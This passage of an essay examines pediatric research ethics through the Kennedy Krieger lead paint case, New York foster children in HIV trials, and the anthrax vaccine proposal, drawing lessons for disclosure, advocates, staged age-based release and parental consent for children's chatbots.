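The trial judges had dismissed both suits because they found that the institute owed the families no legal duty. One judge called the institute "sort of an institutional volunteer in the community". The Maryland Court of Appeals sent both cases back for trial. It held that researchers normally have a special relationship with their subjects that creates legal duties, including a duty to tell them promptly about dangers. Neither a signed consent form nor a review board's approval removes that duty. The court also held that a consent form can be a contract. Here the institute had promised payment and test results, and the families had given it access to their homes and their children's blood.

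Seventeen years later, in *Kennedy Krieger Inst., Inc. v. Partlow*, the same court considered the case of a child who was not a study subject but lived in a study house with a relative who took part. It ruled four to three that the institute owed her a duty of care too, according to Lexis Legal News (2018).

The court's most disputed holding was that no parent can consent to a child's participation in nontherapeutic research, meaning research not designed to benefit its subjects, if there is "any risk of injury or damage to the health of the subject". Read literally, this would ban even a blood draw, and it comes close to making Paul Ramsey's position the law of Maryland. Johns Hopkins and two national associations of universities and medical colleges asked the court to reconsider. The court refused but clarified that by "any risk" it had meant "any articulable risk beyond the minimal kind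 of risk" that comes with doing anything at all. *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, 2005) quotes this clarification.

The clarification seems to allow research in the federal minimal-risk category. It also seems to forbid studies that pose a minor increase over minimal risk and have no benefit to the child, which the federal rules permit under conditions. Nobody can be sure, because the court did not refer to the federal definition.

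Judge Raker, who sat on the court, agreed that the suits should go to trial but objected that the majority had decided facts that belonged to a jury, on a record it had called sparse. She also rejected the majority's comparisons with Nazi experiments and with the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The majority admitted that neither side had fully argued whether parents could consent, so its broadest rule was the one the parties had argued least. Wendler (2004), in *Risk Standards for Pediatric Research*, points out that the court noted the federal risk standards and then endorsed its own.

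The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine declined to judge the case but rejected a ban on research without direct benefit, preferring the federal method of weighing risks and benefits. They reported that many researchers and scholars thought the ruling would stop valuable studies, while others thought research on hazards in the home could continue under it with some changes.

### Can bad housing excuse the exposure?

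The best defense of the study begins with the houses that poor families could otherwise rent. About 95% of private low-income housing in Baltimore contained lead paint, and no family in the study lived in a house with untreated lead hazards. Pollak, a defender of the institute's work, asks whether society could really have torn down every old house, or whether it had to find ways to make them safer. The problem was certainly large. *United States' Infrastructure Bill Contains Hidden $15 Billion Investment in Violence Prevention* gives a figure of more than 65,000 Baltimore children diagnosed with significant blood lead levels between 1993 and 2013. (It blames research projects for much of this, which cannot be right if it means a study of 108 houses.)

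*Justice and Fairness in the Kennedy Krieger Institute Lead Paint Study* goes further and argues that not doing such research causes greater harm, because it deprives poor families of improvements that are within reach. It defends testing cheaper and less effective measures only under limited conditions and on fair terms for participants. There was also good reason to test children's blood as well as the dust, because earlier efforts to remove lead had accidentally increased many children's exposure, as Lanphear, Paulson and Beirne (2006) recall in *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards*.

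Critics reply that the defense treats the city's bad housing as unchangeable. If researchers only have to improve on what a child already has, the poorest children can end up in the riskiest studies. Lanphear and colleagues call this "a kind of societally induced double jeopardy", and the healthy-children standard for minimal risk reflects the same worry. *The ethical aspects of exposome research* summarizes other critics' objection that the researchers had intentionally put children at risk to save money.

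Lanphear and colleagues accept studies of hazards that mainly affect disadvantaged children, provided the findings can help such children. They also suggest benefits for the comparison group, such as help with preventing injuries or the same repairs later.

The defense is fairly convincing for a family like the Higginses. For $315 a month, Catina Higgins would probably have rented another house with lead paint, perhaps one without any repairs. The defense applies less to Ericka Grimes, because she already lived in her house and it apparently received no repairs from the study. It cannot excuse silence about test results to either family. Higgins argued that the June letter misled her into thinking the house was safe. A neighbor outside the study would have had no test results, but she also would have had no reassuring letter, and might have watched the windowsills more closely.

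### What better disclosure would have fixed

The review board's failure was separate from the institute's silence. In May 1992, the board wrote to the lead researcher about the comparison children in modern houses. It noted that federal guidelines were strict about using children as controls when they would not benefit, then suggested describing these children as benefiting because the study would show whether safe housing alone kept their blood lead within acceptable limits. If accepted, such a claim of direct benefit removes the fixed limit on risk. The Maryland Court of Appeals concluded that the board had helped the researchers get around rules meant to protect children, and that such boards are mostly "in-house organs" that care too much about a study's success.

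The letter is weaker evidence than the court suggested. The passage it quoted concerned children in modern houses, for whom the study involved little beyond blood draws, and it does not show what the board thought about the children in groups 1 to 3. It is also unclear whether the federal rules on children bound this study, since the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine reported that the EPA had not formally adopted them as of 2005. Still, the board coached the researchers on how to describe a benefit when its job was to check whether there was one.

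Better disclosure would have fixed much of what went wrong for the mothers, because a parent without any training could have understood and used the missing facts. A fuller consent form would have let them refuse, or join and watch for rising readings. If Hughes had heard about the hot spots in the spring of 1993, she could have concentrated on cleaning them, using the kits the institute gave families. She might also have moved before September.

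But Higgins could not have learned the results in the spring unless somebody had made the laboratory work faster. A parent reading a consent form has no reason to ask how long dust samples take to process. An independent board could have asked, and could have refused approval until the institute set a deadline for reporting results and a blood level at which it would help a family move. Full disclosure lets a parent turn down a badly designed study, but it does not improve the design, and it would have left Higgins choosing among the same cheap houses.

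An outside check was especially important because the institute had a reason to keep families where they were. Its lawyer told the court that the results would be valid only if participants stayed for the full study, but denied that the institute had withheld information to keep them there. The court made no finding that it had, and thought the motives of those involved were mostly proper. A reviewer with no stake in the results can set a reporting deadline without judging anyone's motives.

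The court held that no amount of information could have made this experiment permissible, which seems too strong. It would be much easier to defend a study that repaired houses where children would otherwise have lived with untreated lead, reported every reading within days, and helped families leave when levels rose. But even on the institute's best argument, the permission Hughes and Higgins gave was defective, because a parent cannot agree to a risk that the other party knows about and has not mentioned.

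A company that sells a chatbot for children can be in a similar position. It may have test results or conversation records that point to a danger, it benefits when the child keeps using the product, and the parents who approved the account never see the data. Lanphear and colleagues had already extended the idea from research to commercial products, writing that 75% of the highest-volume chemicals lacked even basic toxicity testing and that pregnant women and children were in effect serving as uninformed subjects.

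The legal parallel is limited because the duty in *Grimes* came from the relationship between researcher and subject. Selling a product does not by itself create that relationship, so families who sue chatbot companies need other grounds. In one respect, the moral case against a chatbot company is stronger than the case against the institute, because the company makes the product that creates the risk, while the institute did not put the lead in the paint.

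The information also differs. The institute could have told Hughes about the lead in her own house and her daughter's blood, on a scale doctors already used, and what to do about it. A company's safety tests usually measure how often a model gives bad answers across many trial conversations. A parent who learned that 5% of long test conversations went badly would not know whether their child had had a similar conversation, or whether 5% was a reason to close the account.

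## Foster children in HIV drug trials: what independent advocates did and did not do

A parent who cannot interpret safety data could rely on someone who can, provided that person works for the child. Since 1983, US research rules have required such a person, called an advocate, for some wards (children in the custody of a state or an agency). Between 1985 and 2005, hundreds of foster children in New York City took part in HIV studies, most of them apparently without an advocate.

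### The rule for wards

*Wards*, section 46.409 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to two of the four risk categories: research with a minor increase over minimal risk and no direct benefit to the child, and research that needs special approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A ward may join such a study only if the study relates to the child's status as a ward, or if it takes place somewhere like a school or hospital and most of the children in it are not wards. This makes it harder for researchers to fill a study with children who have no parent to refuse for them.

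The review board must also require an advocate for each ward, in addition to the child's guardian. The advocate needs the background and experience to act in the child's best interests, and must agree to do so for as long as the child is in the study. Nobody with ties to the research, the investigators or the guardian organization can serve, except members of the review board. That exception is generous if such boards are "in-house organs", as the Maryland court considered them. One advocate can serve several children, and the section sets no upper limit. It also does not provide pay for advocates, give them a right to see medical records, or let them take a child out of a study.

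### Drugs that children could get only in trials

In the late 1980s, doctors began giving adults with HIV new drugs that nobody had properly tested in children. Alan Fleischman, a pediatrician and ethicist who worked in the Bronx at the time, told a congressional hearing in May 2005 that about a quarter of infected children died by the age of five (House Committee on Ways and Means, *Protections for Foster Children Enrolled in Clinical Trials*, 2007). Donald Young, a federal health official, told the same hearing that 16% to 22% of children with AIDS through 1989 were in foster care. Many had parents who had died, were too ill to look after them, or used drugs. Most states allowed foster children only standard medical treatment, and there was no standard treatment for a child with HIV.

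Young's written testimony cited a 1990 study that counted 69 foster children among 432 children in AIDS trials. Nearly three times as many foster children were known to qualify but could not join because researchers could not get permission from a parent or guardian.

New York City's child welfare agency approved its first HIV trial for foster children in January 1989. It accepted only trials that might benefit every foster child who joined, which was stricter than the federal rules. Doctors and advocacy groups complained that children were dying while the agency deliberated, so in 1991 it began using a panel of physicians to recommend trials more quickly. Researchers needed a birth parent's permission if the parent still had parental rights. If nobody could find the parent, or the child was free for adoption, the agency's commissioner decided.

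### The accusations and the review

*A Matter of Justice* (2014), an essay by a lawyer for foster children who also sat on a review board, describes how these trials became a scandal. In 2004 the writer Liam Scheff alleged that a children's home in Manhattan was using children with AIDS as test animals. He also alleged that surgeons had put feeding tubes into children who refused the drugs, without their families' consent, and that children made ill by the drugs were left to die. A BBC documentary brought the story to audiences abroad.

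*AIDS Drugs Tested On Foster Kids*, an Associated Press investigation that CBS News published in May 2005, found that foster children in at least seven states had taken part in more than four dozen federally funded studies. Illinois officials believed none of their nearly 200 foster children in AIDS studies had an advocate, although researchers had signed a guarantee to appoint one for each. New York City could find records of advocates for only 142 of 465 children, although its own policy required them.

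The city asked the Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit research organization, to investigate. Ross, Lifflander and colleagues (2009), in *The Experiences of New York City Foster Children in HIV/AIDS Clinical Trials*, reviewed the welfare files of 796 children and identified 532 who had taken part in 88 trials and observational studies. Of the 88 studies, 65 tested medicines.

The reviewers did not find support for the worst accusations. Eighty of the 532 children died in foster care, 25 of them while in a medication trial, but Vera's medical staff did not find that a trial drug had directly caused any of the deaths. Some children had serious side effects, such as severe anemia or reduced liver function, and in many cases doctors adjusted the treatment as the trial's rules required. City health data suggested, though not conclusively, that joining a study had not raised the risk of death.

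The files also contained no evidence that the agency had taken children from parents for refusing a trial, or that anyone had been paid incentives for enrolling them. The agency did remove some children in disputes over HIV drugs that doctors prescribed outside trials, which may have contributed to the suspicion. Foster children made up 30% of the city's enrollments in the 16 trials with usable figures. *A Matter of Justice* reports that almost 40% of the city's HIV-positive children were in foster care, so if both figures are right, foster children were underrepresented in those trials. The racial mix of the foster children in trials was close to that of all the city's children with HIV.

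For 21% of medication trial enrollments made during foster care, the welfare files had no signed consent form. In at least seven enrollments, the person who signed had no legal authority to do so, and in at least two cases the files indicate that someone ignored the parents' wishes. Sixty-four children joined medication trials that the panel of physicians had never reviewed.

New York State's health department refused to let Vera see the medical and research records, which leaves a large gap in all of these findings. Those records may contain some of the missing consent forms, as well as evidence of harms that no social worker wrote down. The review is good evidence against a scheme to seize children for experiments, but weaker evidence on how much individual children suffered.

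### Access to treatment and the state as guardian

The doctors who ran the trials remembered them as saving children's lives. Andrew Wiznia, who treated children with HIV in the Bronx, wrote to the House Committee on Ways and Means that in 1989 he went to one or two funerals a month for patients or their parents. By 2005 his program cared for more than 250 infected children, and one had died in the previous year. Wiznia also wrote that new drugs reached children one to three years after adults. A foster child who had to wait for an approved drug might have died before receiving it.

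Critics questioned who was giving permission. The children's legal guardian was often a government agency that had many other children to look after and was under pressure to approve trials faster. Roberta Harris, a Wisconsin welfare official, told the hearing that even birth parents may not feel free to refuse when the request comes from the agency that decides when their child can come home. Arthur Caplan, an ethicist quoted in the Associated Press investigation, argued that advocates were essential precisely because of the medical crisis and the uncertainty about toxic drugs.

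Both sides are persuasive, but they mostly address different questions. Foster children's need for treatment is a strong reason to let them into trials, but it does little to justify leaving out the advocate. Fleischman's hospitals in the Bronx enrolled foster children and appointed a physician who discussed the trials with each foster family and helped them decide, although federal rules did not require one.

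The best argument against requiring more advocates is that it would cause delay. Alfred Sommer, a dean at Johns Hopkins, warned the committee that extending the rule to trials with a prospect of direct benefit would create a substantial barrier and no clear added protection. The barrier is believable, since many eligible children in the 1990 study had already missed out for lack of a signature. His claim about protection is harder to judge, because when the committee's chairman asked whether children with advocates had done better, Young knew of no information on the subject.

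### Why so few children had an advocate

New York's stricter standard probably made advocates less common, because a trial that might benefit every child in it normally falls under section 46.405, where federal rules do not require an advocate. At first the city had even classed such trials as medical treatment rather than research. That left the city's own policy as the main reason to appoint an advocate.

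The review board chooses the category, so it also decides whether the rule for wards applies. The Office for Human Research Protections (2005), the federal office that enforces the research rules, examined four HIV trials at Columbia University Medical Center after a complaint. Columbia replied that every child who faced more than minimal risk also had a prospect of direct benefit, so the rule on advocates did not apply. The office found no evidence that Columbia's board had made the findings the rules require for research on children, including the classification Columbia was defending. It declined to decide whether that classification was correct.

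One of the four was a placebo-controlled safety trial of experimental HIV vaccines, in which a benefit to each child is much less plausible than in a trial of a drug that already helped adults. A board in Oakland, California, also placed this trial in the direct-benefit category and allowed wards to join, according to another letter from the Office for Human Research Protections (2006). People who want a study to go ahead have every reason to describe it as beneficial, and here that description also meant they did not have to find an advocate.

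The word "ward" leaves out some foster children too. The University of Utah IRB's *Wards of State* (2025) defines a ward as a child in the legal custody of the state or another agency. Harris testified that parents in Wisconsin usually keep legal custody when their child enters foster care. Under that definition, most foster children there would have no federal right to an advocate in any study.

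People in the system also misunderstood the rule. An official in the AIDS division of the National Institutes of Health wrongly stated that every foster child in research must have an advocate, without exception. Young told the hearing that the advocate makes the decision for the child, but the rule does not say so. Ross and colleagues found that many researchers and some welfare staff did not understand the role. In at least six cases, the person appointed had what the reviewers considered forbidden ties to the research institution or a welfare agency.

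Finally, the federal rule provided no money for advocates and no system for checking that boards appointed them. The National Institutes of Health paid for the trials but did not track appointments, and Young could not say how many people had ever served as advocates. To comply, a board had to find a qualified outsider willing to follow a sick child for years, but it could skip the search without federal officials noticing.

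After the scandal, many institutions found it easier to leave foster children out of studies. When it closed the case, the Office for Human Research Protections (2006) noted Columbia's report that none of the university's 441 active studies of children had approval to enroll wards. *A Matter of Justice* reports that its author helped review more than 200 studies in three years and saw one that would have admitted foster children, which the board approved on condition that the researchers exclude them. The essay also describes an asthma study in poor urban neighborhoods that excluded children living with foster parents, although such children often have badly managed asthma and could have benefited from the close monitoring.

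### What an advocate needs

Independence is the one condition the federal rule states clearly, and New York still had trouble meeting it. Few people understood pediatric HIV, and most of them knew each other professionally. Ross and colleagues concluded that the city had little choice but to recruit its expert advisers from this small circle, which created real or apparent conflicts of interest. An advocate chosen from the same circle would have had the same problem. One group told the committee that the family court should appoint the advocate and hold them accountable, so that the board reviewing the study would not choose who oversees the study.

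Advocates who are both independent and competent are hard to find, because the outsiders with the fewest ties usually know the least. Many of the consent forms in New York contained technical language that people without medical training would struggle to follow. An advocate who could not understand the forms would have contributed little beyond a signature. The physician in the Bronx presumably understood the drugs, but worked at what Fleischman called "one of our public hospitals", so it is unclear how independent that advice was.

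An advocate needs information about the whole study as well as the child. In the 1990s, researchers tested the drug dapsone for preventing pneumonia in children with HIV, and Illinois approved two or three foster children to take part. Significantly more children died in the group that took it daily than in the group that took it weekly. The researchers could not explain the difference and did not think the drug had directly caused the deaths. An advocate with one child's complete medical file could not have seen this pattern, because seeing it required comparing the groups. Vera could not get the medical records even with the city's support, so a lone advocate with no legal right to them would have had little chance of getting them.

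The advocate also needs some power to stop the child's participation. Under the federal rule, an advocate who thinks a child should leave a trial can tell the guardian, but the guardian can ignore the advice. An absolute veto would have been dangerous in the HIV trials, because leaving could mean losing the only available treatment. It would have been safer to let the advocate pause the research procedures while a judge or another independent doctor reviewed the case, as long as the child kept receiving any drug that was helping.

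An advocate has to do all this for as long as the study lasts. Vinnie DiPoalo, whose adopted son took part in three AIDS drug trials, told the Associated Press that a foster parent may have a child for only three months, but "someone needs to be watching all the time". Moira Szilagyi, who testified for the American Academy of Pediatrics, also saw continuity as part of the advocate's job. Young described the job as a yes-or-no decision, but an advocate who made only that decision would miss any side effects that appeared later.

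### An advocate for a child who uses a chatbot

The federal rule assumes that a ward may lack a parent who cares about them. Most children who use chatbots have such a parent, but the parent doesn't know enough about chatbots, so expert advice would probably help more than a second guardian. An advocate on the federal model makes the most sense for foster children who use chatbots, because they may lack both a constant parent and anyone who understands the product.

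It would be fairly easy to make the advocate independent. A court or public agency could appoint the advocate and cover the costs with a charge on AI companies, so that neither the company nor the guardian chose the person. Finding a competent advocate would be harder, because the person should understand both children and how a model's behavior changes over long conversations. Many people who understand those changes well work for AI companies, and the circle of experts may be as small as the one in New York.

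Access is the hardest condition to meet. An advocate who cannot read the conversations knows little more than the parent does, but a child who knows that an adult reads everything may stop confiding, as Lord Fraser feared girls would with their doctors. Access could be limited to conversations the child agrees to share, or to those in which the company's software flags a danger, but the second option would let the company decide what the advocate sees. The advocate would also need the company's test results and its figures on harm across all young users, because one child's file would not be enough, as in the dapsone study.

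Stopping a child's use of a chatbot is simple in one way, because the child does not lose the only treatment for a fatal disease. But the child can open another account or switch to a competitor within minutes. An advocate who could make the company suspend a harmful feature would protect more children than one who could only close a single child's account.

One advocate per child is not feasible for a popular product. If a million children used it and each got an hour of an advocate's time a month, they would need 12 million hours a year, or about 6,700 full-time advocates. New York could not document advocates for most of 465 children. Young imagined each advocate being responsible for one to three children, and at that rate a million children would need at least 330,000 advocates. The federal rule's wording would allow a single advocate for all of them, but that person could not know what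 was best for any particular child.

For large numbers of children, a representative for the whole group is a better model than an advocate for each child. This model came up at the hearing in a different argument, when Congressman Pete Stark complained that boards reviewing research on prisoners had to include a prisoners' representative, while foster children had none. A small office could likewise represent all the children who use an AI product, with its own experts, a right to the company's data, and authority to suspend features for young users. Outside auditors could supply some of the evidence. Parents would still have to notice whether their own child is lonely or believes whatever the chatbot writes, because the office would not know. Individual advocates could then serve the much smaller number of children without a reliable parent, including those whose conversations suggest that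 the danger is at home.

If the law made each company find and fund an advocate for every foster child on its service, the cheapest way to comply would be to close those children's accounts, much as many research institutions found it easier to leave foster children out of their studies. If a public agency paid for the advocates through a fee on all companies, most of that incentive would disappear.

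## The anthrax vaccine proposal: what to do when experts do not know the risk either

Even an independent, well-funded advocate depends on someone having measured the risks to the child. In January 2012, Kathleen Sebelius, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, asked a group of ethics advisers whether researchers could ethically test an anthrax vaccine on healthy children before any attack. Nobody had measured the trial's risks, and the children would benefit only if an attack came.

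The advisers were the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, whose thirteen members included doctors, lawyers, philosophers and public-health officials. They published their answer, *Safeguarding Children*, in March 2013. John Arras, a philosopher on the commission, said it was "by far" the most difficult of their reports, according to the University of Virginia's *Arras, Bioethics Panel Face Toughest Test Yet With Anthrax Vaccine Research*.

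### How the question arose

Anthrax is a bacterium whose spores kill about three-quarters of the people who inhale them. Five Americans died in 2001 after someone sent spores through the mail. In 2011, officials simulated a much larger attack on San Francisco, in an exercise called Dark Zephyr, and estimated that up to 7.6 million people could be exposed, about a quarter of them children. The government had stockpiled millions of doses of vaccine, but nobody had tested it on a child. Alexander Garza, the chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, recalled that when someone asked how to protect the children, "there was no answer" (quoted in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Needle and threat*).

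Doctors can treat exposed children with antibiotics, but the course lasts 60 days and spores may linger for longer. Planners therefore wanted to use the vaccine as well. More than a million service members had received it. Side effects were usually no worse than a sore arm, tiredness or a headache, and fewer than one in 100,000 had a severe allergic reaction. But doctors did not even know what dose to give children. Michael Anderson, who represented the American Academy of Pediatrics, asked the Commission whether a six-year-old's dose should be based on weight or age.

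In October 2011, the National Biodefense Science Board, which advised the government, recommended testing the anthrax vaccine in children if the trial passed an ethical review. The strongest reason was that children would get the vaccine in an attack anyway. RAPS's *Are medical countermeasures meeting the potential* explains that without trial data, doctors could give it only under a research protocol, so parents would have to sign a consent form in the middle of a disaster. Some parents might be missing. A small trial beforehand would spare a very large number of children from being the first to try the vaccine. But the attack might never come, and Mark Schreiner, who chaired the review board at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called it "very much a hypothetical threat" in Relias Media's *Pediatric vaccine trial receives ethics review*.

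### Why parental permission could not settle it

Some parents would probably have agreed. An emergency official from Hartford, Connecticut, told the Commission that police officers, firefighters and other first responders would be willing to enroll their children. But to weigh the decision, parents needed to know how likely an attack was and how dangerous the vaccine was for a child, and even the Commission could not find out. Arras said of the chance of an attack, "Homeland Security knows but it's not sharing anything with us." Garza, who worked at Homeland Security, said only that the chance was low and hard to quantify.

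The Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore had readings that would have helped Viola Hughes and Catina Higgins decide. With the anthrax vaccine, researchers writing the most honest consent form possible would have had to tell parents that nobody knew the risk.

The biodefense board classified the risk as more than minimal, mostly because the vaccine's side effects in children were unknown, according to Channels TV's *Test of anthrax vaccine in children approved* (2013). That seems right, because calling a risk minimal means claiming that it is no greater than the risks of everyday life, and that claim needs evidence. The classification also ruled out the usual routes to approval. Section 46.405 requires a prospect of direct benefit, which the trial did not offer, and section 46.406 covers only research on a disorder or condition that the children already have.

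Witnesses disagreed about how far the danger of an attack could justify a risk to the children in the trial. The philosopher David DeGrazia objected to treating children's rights as something "to be balanced against goals". The pediatrician Alan Fleischman would have accepted slightly more than a minor increase over minimal risk if thousands of children might otherwise die. He would have allowed pain, significant swelling and a few days off school, but not a likelihood of death or disability.

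### The Commission's answer

The Commission described the order in which researchers would have to work, but it did not approve or reject a trial. It left later reviewers to judge any actual proposal.

Researchers would begin with what they could learn without children, from computer models, animals and more trials in adults. CIDRAP News' *Bioethics panel sets bar high for medical countermeasure studies in kids* (2013) reports that Amy Gutmann, who chaired the Commission, gave the example of testing whether smaller doses still work. Researchers would then study the youngest adults, aged 18 to 20, who can consent for themselves. If the vaccine proved safe for them, reviewers might be able to infer that it posed no more than minimal risk to 16- and 17-year-olds, whose bodies are not very different. A trial in that group would provide evidence for judging the risk to the next younger group,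 and so on. This method, called age de-escalation, would continue to a younger group only if reviewers judged that the risk to that group was also minimal.

This method is attractive because researchers predict each age group's reaction from a group only a few years older and test that prediction in the next trial, rather than predicting a six-year-old's reaction from soldiers' reactions. Although the first step below age 18 is probably the smallest biologically, it is the largest ethically because a 17-year-old cannot give the consent that an 18-year-old can.

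If researchers could not design a study with minimal risk, they would have to seek national review under section 46.407. That section sets no maximum risk, but the Commission added one for trials held before an attack. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, researchers would have to show that a minimal-risk study was impossible, and their study could pose only a minor increase over minimal risk. Gutmann compared this level of risk to that of a skin biopsy or a chest X-ray.

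The Commission also spelled out what the section leaves vague. Reviewers would judge the seriousness of the problem by the consequences of exposure, the likelihood of exposure and the importance of what researchers could learn from the study. Sponsors would need a sound research design, a plan to distribute the vaccine fairly in an attack, and a plan to treat or compensate any child injured in the study, and they would have to consult the community. Parents would still have to give permission, and children their assent. The government would involve the public in the review, publish its reasons for approving or rejecting the study, and report on its progress. In its blog post *Revisiting Research Ethics* (2013), the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues justified this openness by arguing that individual children would bear risks for the benefit of children as a class.

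### How much national review can settle

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects proposed national review in its 1977 report on children. It wanted a national ethics body to examine in public the studies that local boards could not resolve. Under the rule the government adopted, the Secretary may also approve a study by finding that it fits one of the ordinary categories after all. Researchers rarely use national review. Christine Grady, a member of the 2012 Commission, expected a panel on the anthrax vaccine to include members of the public as well as experts in pediatrics.

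Such a panel would have to judge how likely an attack is, which the Commission had been unable to learn. It would need access to secret intelligence or have to take the government's word. The Commission's limit on risk makes a wrong judgment less dangerous, because if the panel overestimates the threat, the children in the trial would still face only a small risk. But the limit is vague, and boards apply it inconsistently. One national panel would at least give a single answer for each study, unlike the fifteen boards that reviewed the diabetes trial.

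In May 2012, while the Commission was still at work, Ross White doubted that any single advisory body should decide. He complained in The Hastings Center's *Anthrax Vaccine Trials for Children* that the Commission seemed to be there as a "rubber stamp". At the meeting he attended, only one questioner came from outside science, medicine and academia, a mother worried about vaccine side effects in her children. The Commission's refusal to endorse a trial answers the rubber-stamp complaint, and its demand for public involvement partly answers his concern about who gets a say.

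White also thought doctors should rely on antibiotics and expose children to the vaccine's risks only after an attack. The Commission agreed that researchers should prepare studies that could begin as soon as an attack happened, when the vaccine might benefit the children who received it. This avoids putting any child at risk for an attack that never comes, but doctors would have to guess the dose for the first children vaccinated.

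### Can one age group stand in for the next?

Researchers working for the government tried out the first comparison in *Evaluation of anthrax vaccine safety in 18 to 20 year olds* (King, Gao and colleagues, 2015). They pooled data from four earlier trials and compared 74 people aged 18 to 20 with 243 aged 21 to 29. All received three doses over four weeks and kept a diary of symptoms for seven days after each dose. The younger group reported a reaction at the injection site in 79.2% of diaries and the older group in 83.8%. For symptoms such as fever and headache, the figures were 45.4% and 50.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and nobody had a serious adverse event. Among those whose blood the researchers tested, similar proportions of each group had at least a fourfold rise in antibodies.

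This is encouraging about common reactions, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. When none of 74 people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 volunteers. No trial in children would be that large, so reviewers would have to infer the rare dangers from adults, and the trials would be too small to test that inference.

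King and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the method "raises significant ethical and regulatory issues". They also cite earlier evidence that injection-site reactions become less common with age, which suggests that children might have more of them. If each group reacts slightly worse than the next older group, every step can look acceptable even though the youngest children react far worse than the adults. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each group with a fixed limit as well as with the previous group.

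The steps are also biologically unequal. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2020-2021* points to differences between the immune systems of children and adolescents that may affect how well a vaccine works. *Bivalent RSVpreF Subunit Vaccine Safety and Immunogenicity in Seropositive 2–<18 Year Olds* explains that a recent trial of a vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus, put children aged two to four in a separate group, partly because they have smaller airways and have usually had fewer infections. The researchers began with older children, as regulators recommend and vaccine developers often do.

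Some trials let an independent group control each step. *Methodology for the Pediatric Dose Optimization for Seizures in Emergency Medical Services* describes a study in which ambulance crews used a new way of choosing the dose of a seizure drug, at first only for children aged 2 to 13. A safety board had to examine the results before the crews could use it on younger children. But the children in this study needed treatment, unlike those who would take part in an anthrax trial.

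Testing the vaccine in older children first also makes the youngest wait longest. Fewer than 10% of the COVID-19 treatment and prevention trials that began between 2020 and 2022 were open to children, and the youngest were the most likely to be excluded, according to *Enrollment of Pediatric Patients in COVID-19 Interventional Trials*. If an anthrax attack came halfway through the sequence, doctors would know least about the youngest children, whose dose is the hardest to guess.

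The proposal has made little visible progress. The Food and Drug Administration's advisers discussed the ethics of such research in September 2013, and in 2015 King and colleagues called for a proper trial comparing 18- to 20-year-olds with older adults. A later trial of a newer anthrax vaccine, AV7909, enrolled only people aged 18 to 65, according to Veeva's *Velocity an anthrax vaccine clinical study*. The government does not appear to have tested either vaccine in children.

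### Releasing a chatbot by age

A company could release a chatbot in the same order. Young adults would use it first, an outside reviewer would study how they fared, and 16- and 17-year-olds would get access only if the results suggested a low risk. Google has followed roughly this order. It opened its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, to adults in March 2023 and to teenagers that November, and in 2025 it began offering Gemini to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts. But Google does not appear to have published results for each age group or let an outsider decide when the next group could start.

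That decision is the most useful part of the Commission's method. If regulators treated an unknown risk to children as more than minimal, as the biodefense board did, a company would have to produce evidence from older users before offering a new feature to younger ones. The company could include this evidence in a risk assessment like the one California's 2026 chatbot law requires.

In some respects, chatbots are easier to study this way than vaccines. A million young adults may use one within weeks, so a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 would reach about ten of them. A company can also withdraw a chatbot feature overnight, unlike a vaccine that has already been injected. Finding those ten cases would still be difficult, because some young people become severely distressed whether or not they use a chatbot. Reviewers would need a comparison group, such as users who get the feature a few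 months later.

Testing on young adults works only if they use the version meant for teenagers. Companies often give minors stricter settings, and Arif and colleagues found that models answered children's questions better when an instruction gave the child's age, so testing the adult version would mean testing a different product. Even with the right version, an 18-year-old may laugh at a reply that a 12-year-old believes, so the results are less informative for each younger age group.

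Updates are a bigger problem. The anthrax vaccine has a fixed formula, so data from soldiers are still useful years later. Suppose a company watched each of four age groups for six months, starting with young adults and ending with children of 10 to 12. The sequence would take two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times before it finished. It could keep children on an older model that had completed the sequence, and start again with young adults after any major change. But the newer model might be safer, in which case the delay would harm the children. A reasonable compromise would let companies add safety fixes after a short test, but make them repeat the full sequence when they add something like long-term memory or a romantic persona.

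Children are also likely to get access before the release stage meant for them. A 12-year-old can easily type in a false date of birth, whereas no child could obtain the anthrax vaccine by lying about their age. Staged release therefore needs reliable age assurance, meaning a method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Otherwise the youngest users will be part of the first test, and the company will count them as adults.

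Some psychological harms may take longer to appear than a company could reasonably wait before moving to a younger group. The anthrax researchers looked for serious reactions for at least 30 days after each dose. If a child gradually stops confiding in friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to, the effect might not be clear for years, and by then younger groups would already be using the product. The company could keep following the first groups after the next ones had started, and a regulator could make it withdraw the product from younger users if the older ones began to do badly.

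## Parental consent online: what the law asks and what parents can judge

In the United States, a company usually needs a parent's agreement to offer a chatbot to children under 13. This requirement comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule. COPPA calls the agreement "verifiable parental consent", although pediatricians would call it permission. The parent agrees to what the company does with the child's data, and COPPA does not require anyone to ask whether the product is safe.

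### Whom COPPA covers

The current eCFR text of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* defines a child as anyone under 13. The rule covers commercial services directed to children, and any other commercial service whose operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, animated characters, music and advertising, and evidence about who uses it.

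A general-purpose chatbot is probably not directed to children, so its operator needs a parent's agreement only if the operator knows that a particular user is under 13. A service that attracts children without mainly targeting them can ask all visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. Some people wanted a stronger check than the user's own word. The FTC declined to require one in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the latest amendments, because it lacked evidence about the benefits and burdens.

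COPPA stops applying when a child turns 13, so a 13-year-old needs nobody's permission under it. Congress set that cutoff without finding that 13-year-olds can judge online services, whereas the *Gillick* test depends on whether a child understands the particular decision. For children under 13, COPPA requires the operator to get the parent's agreement but not the child's assent.

### What the parent agrees to

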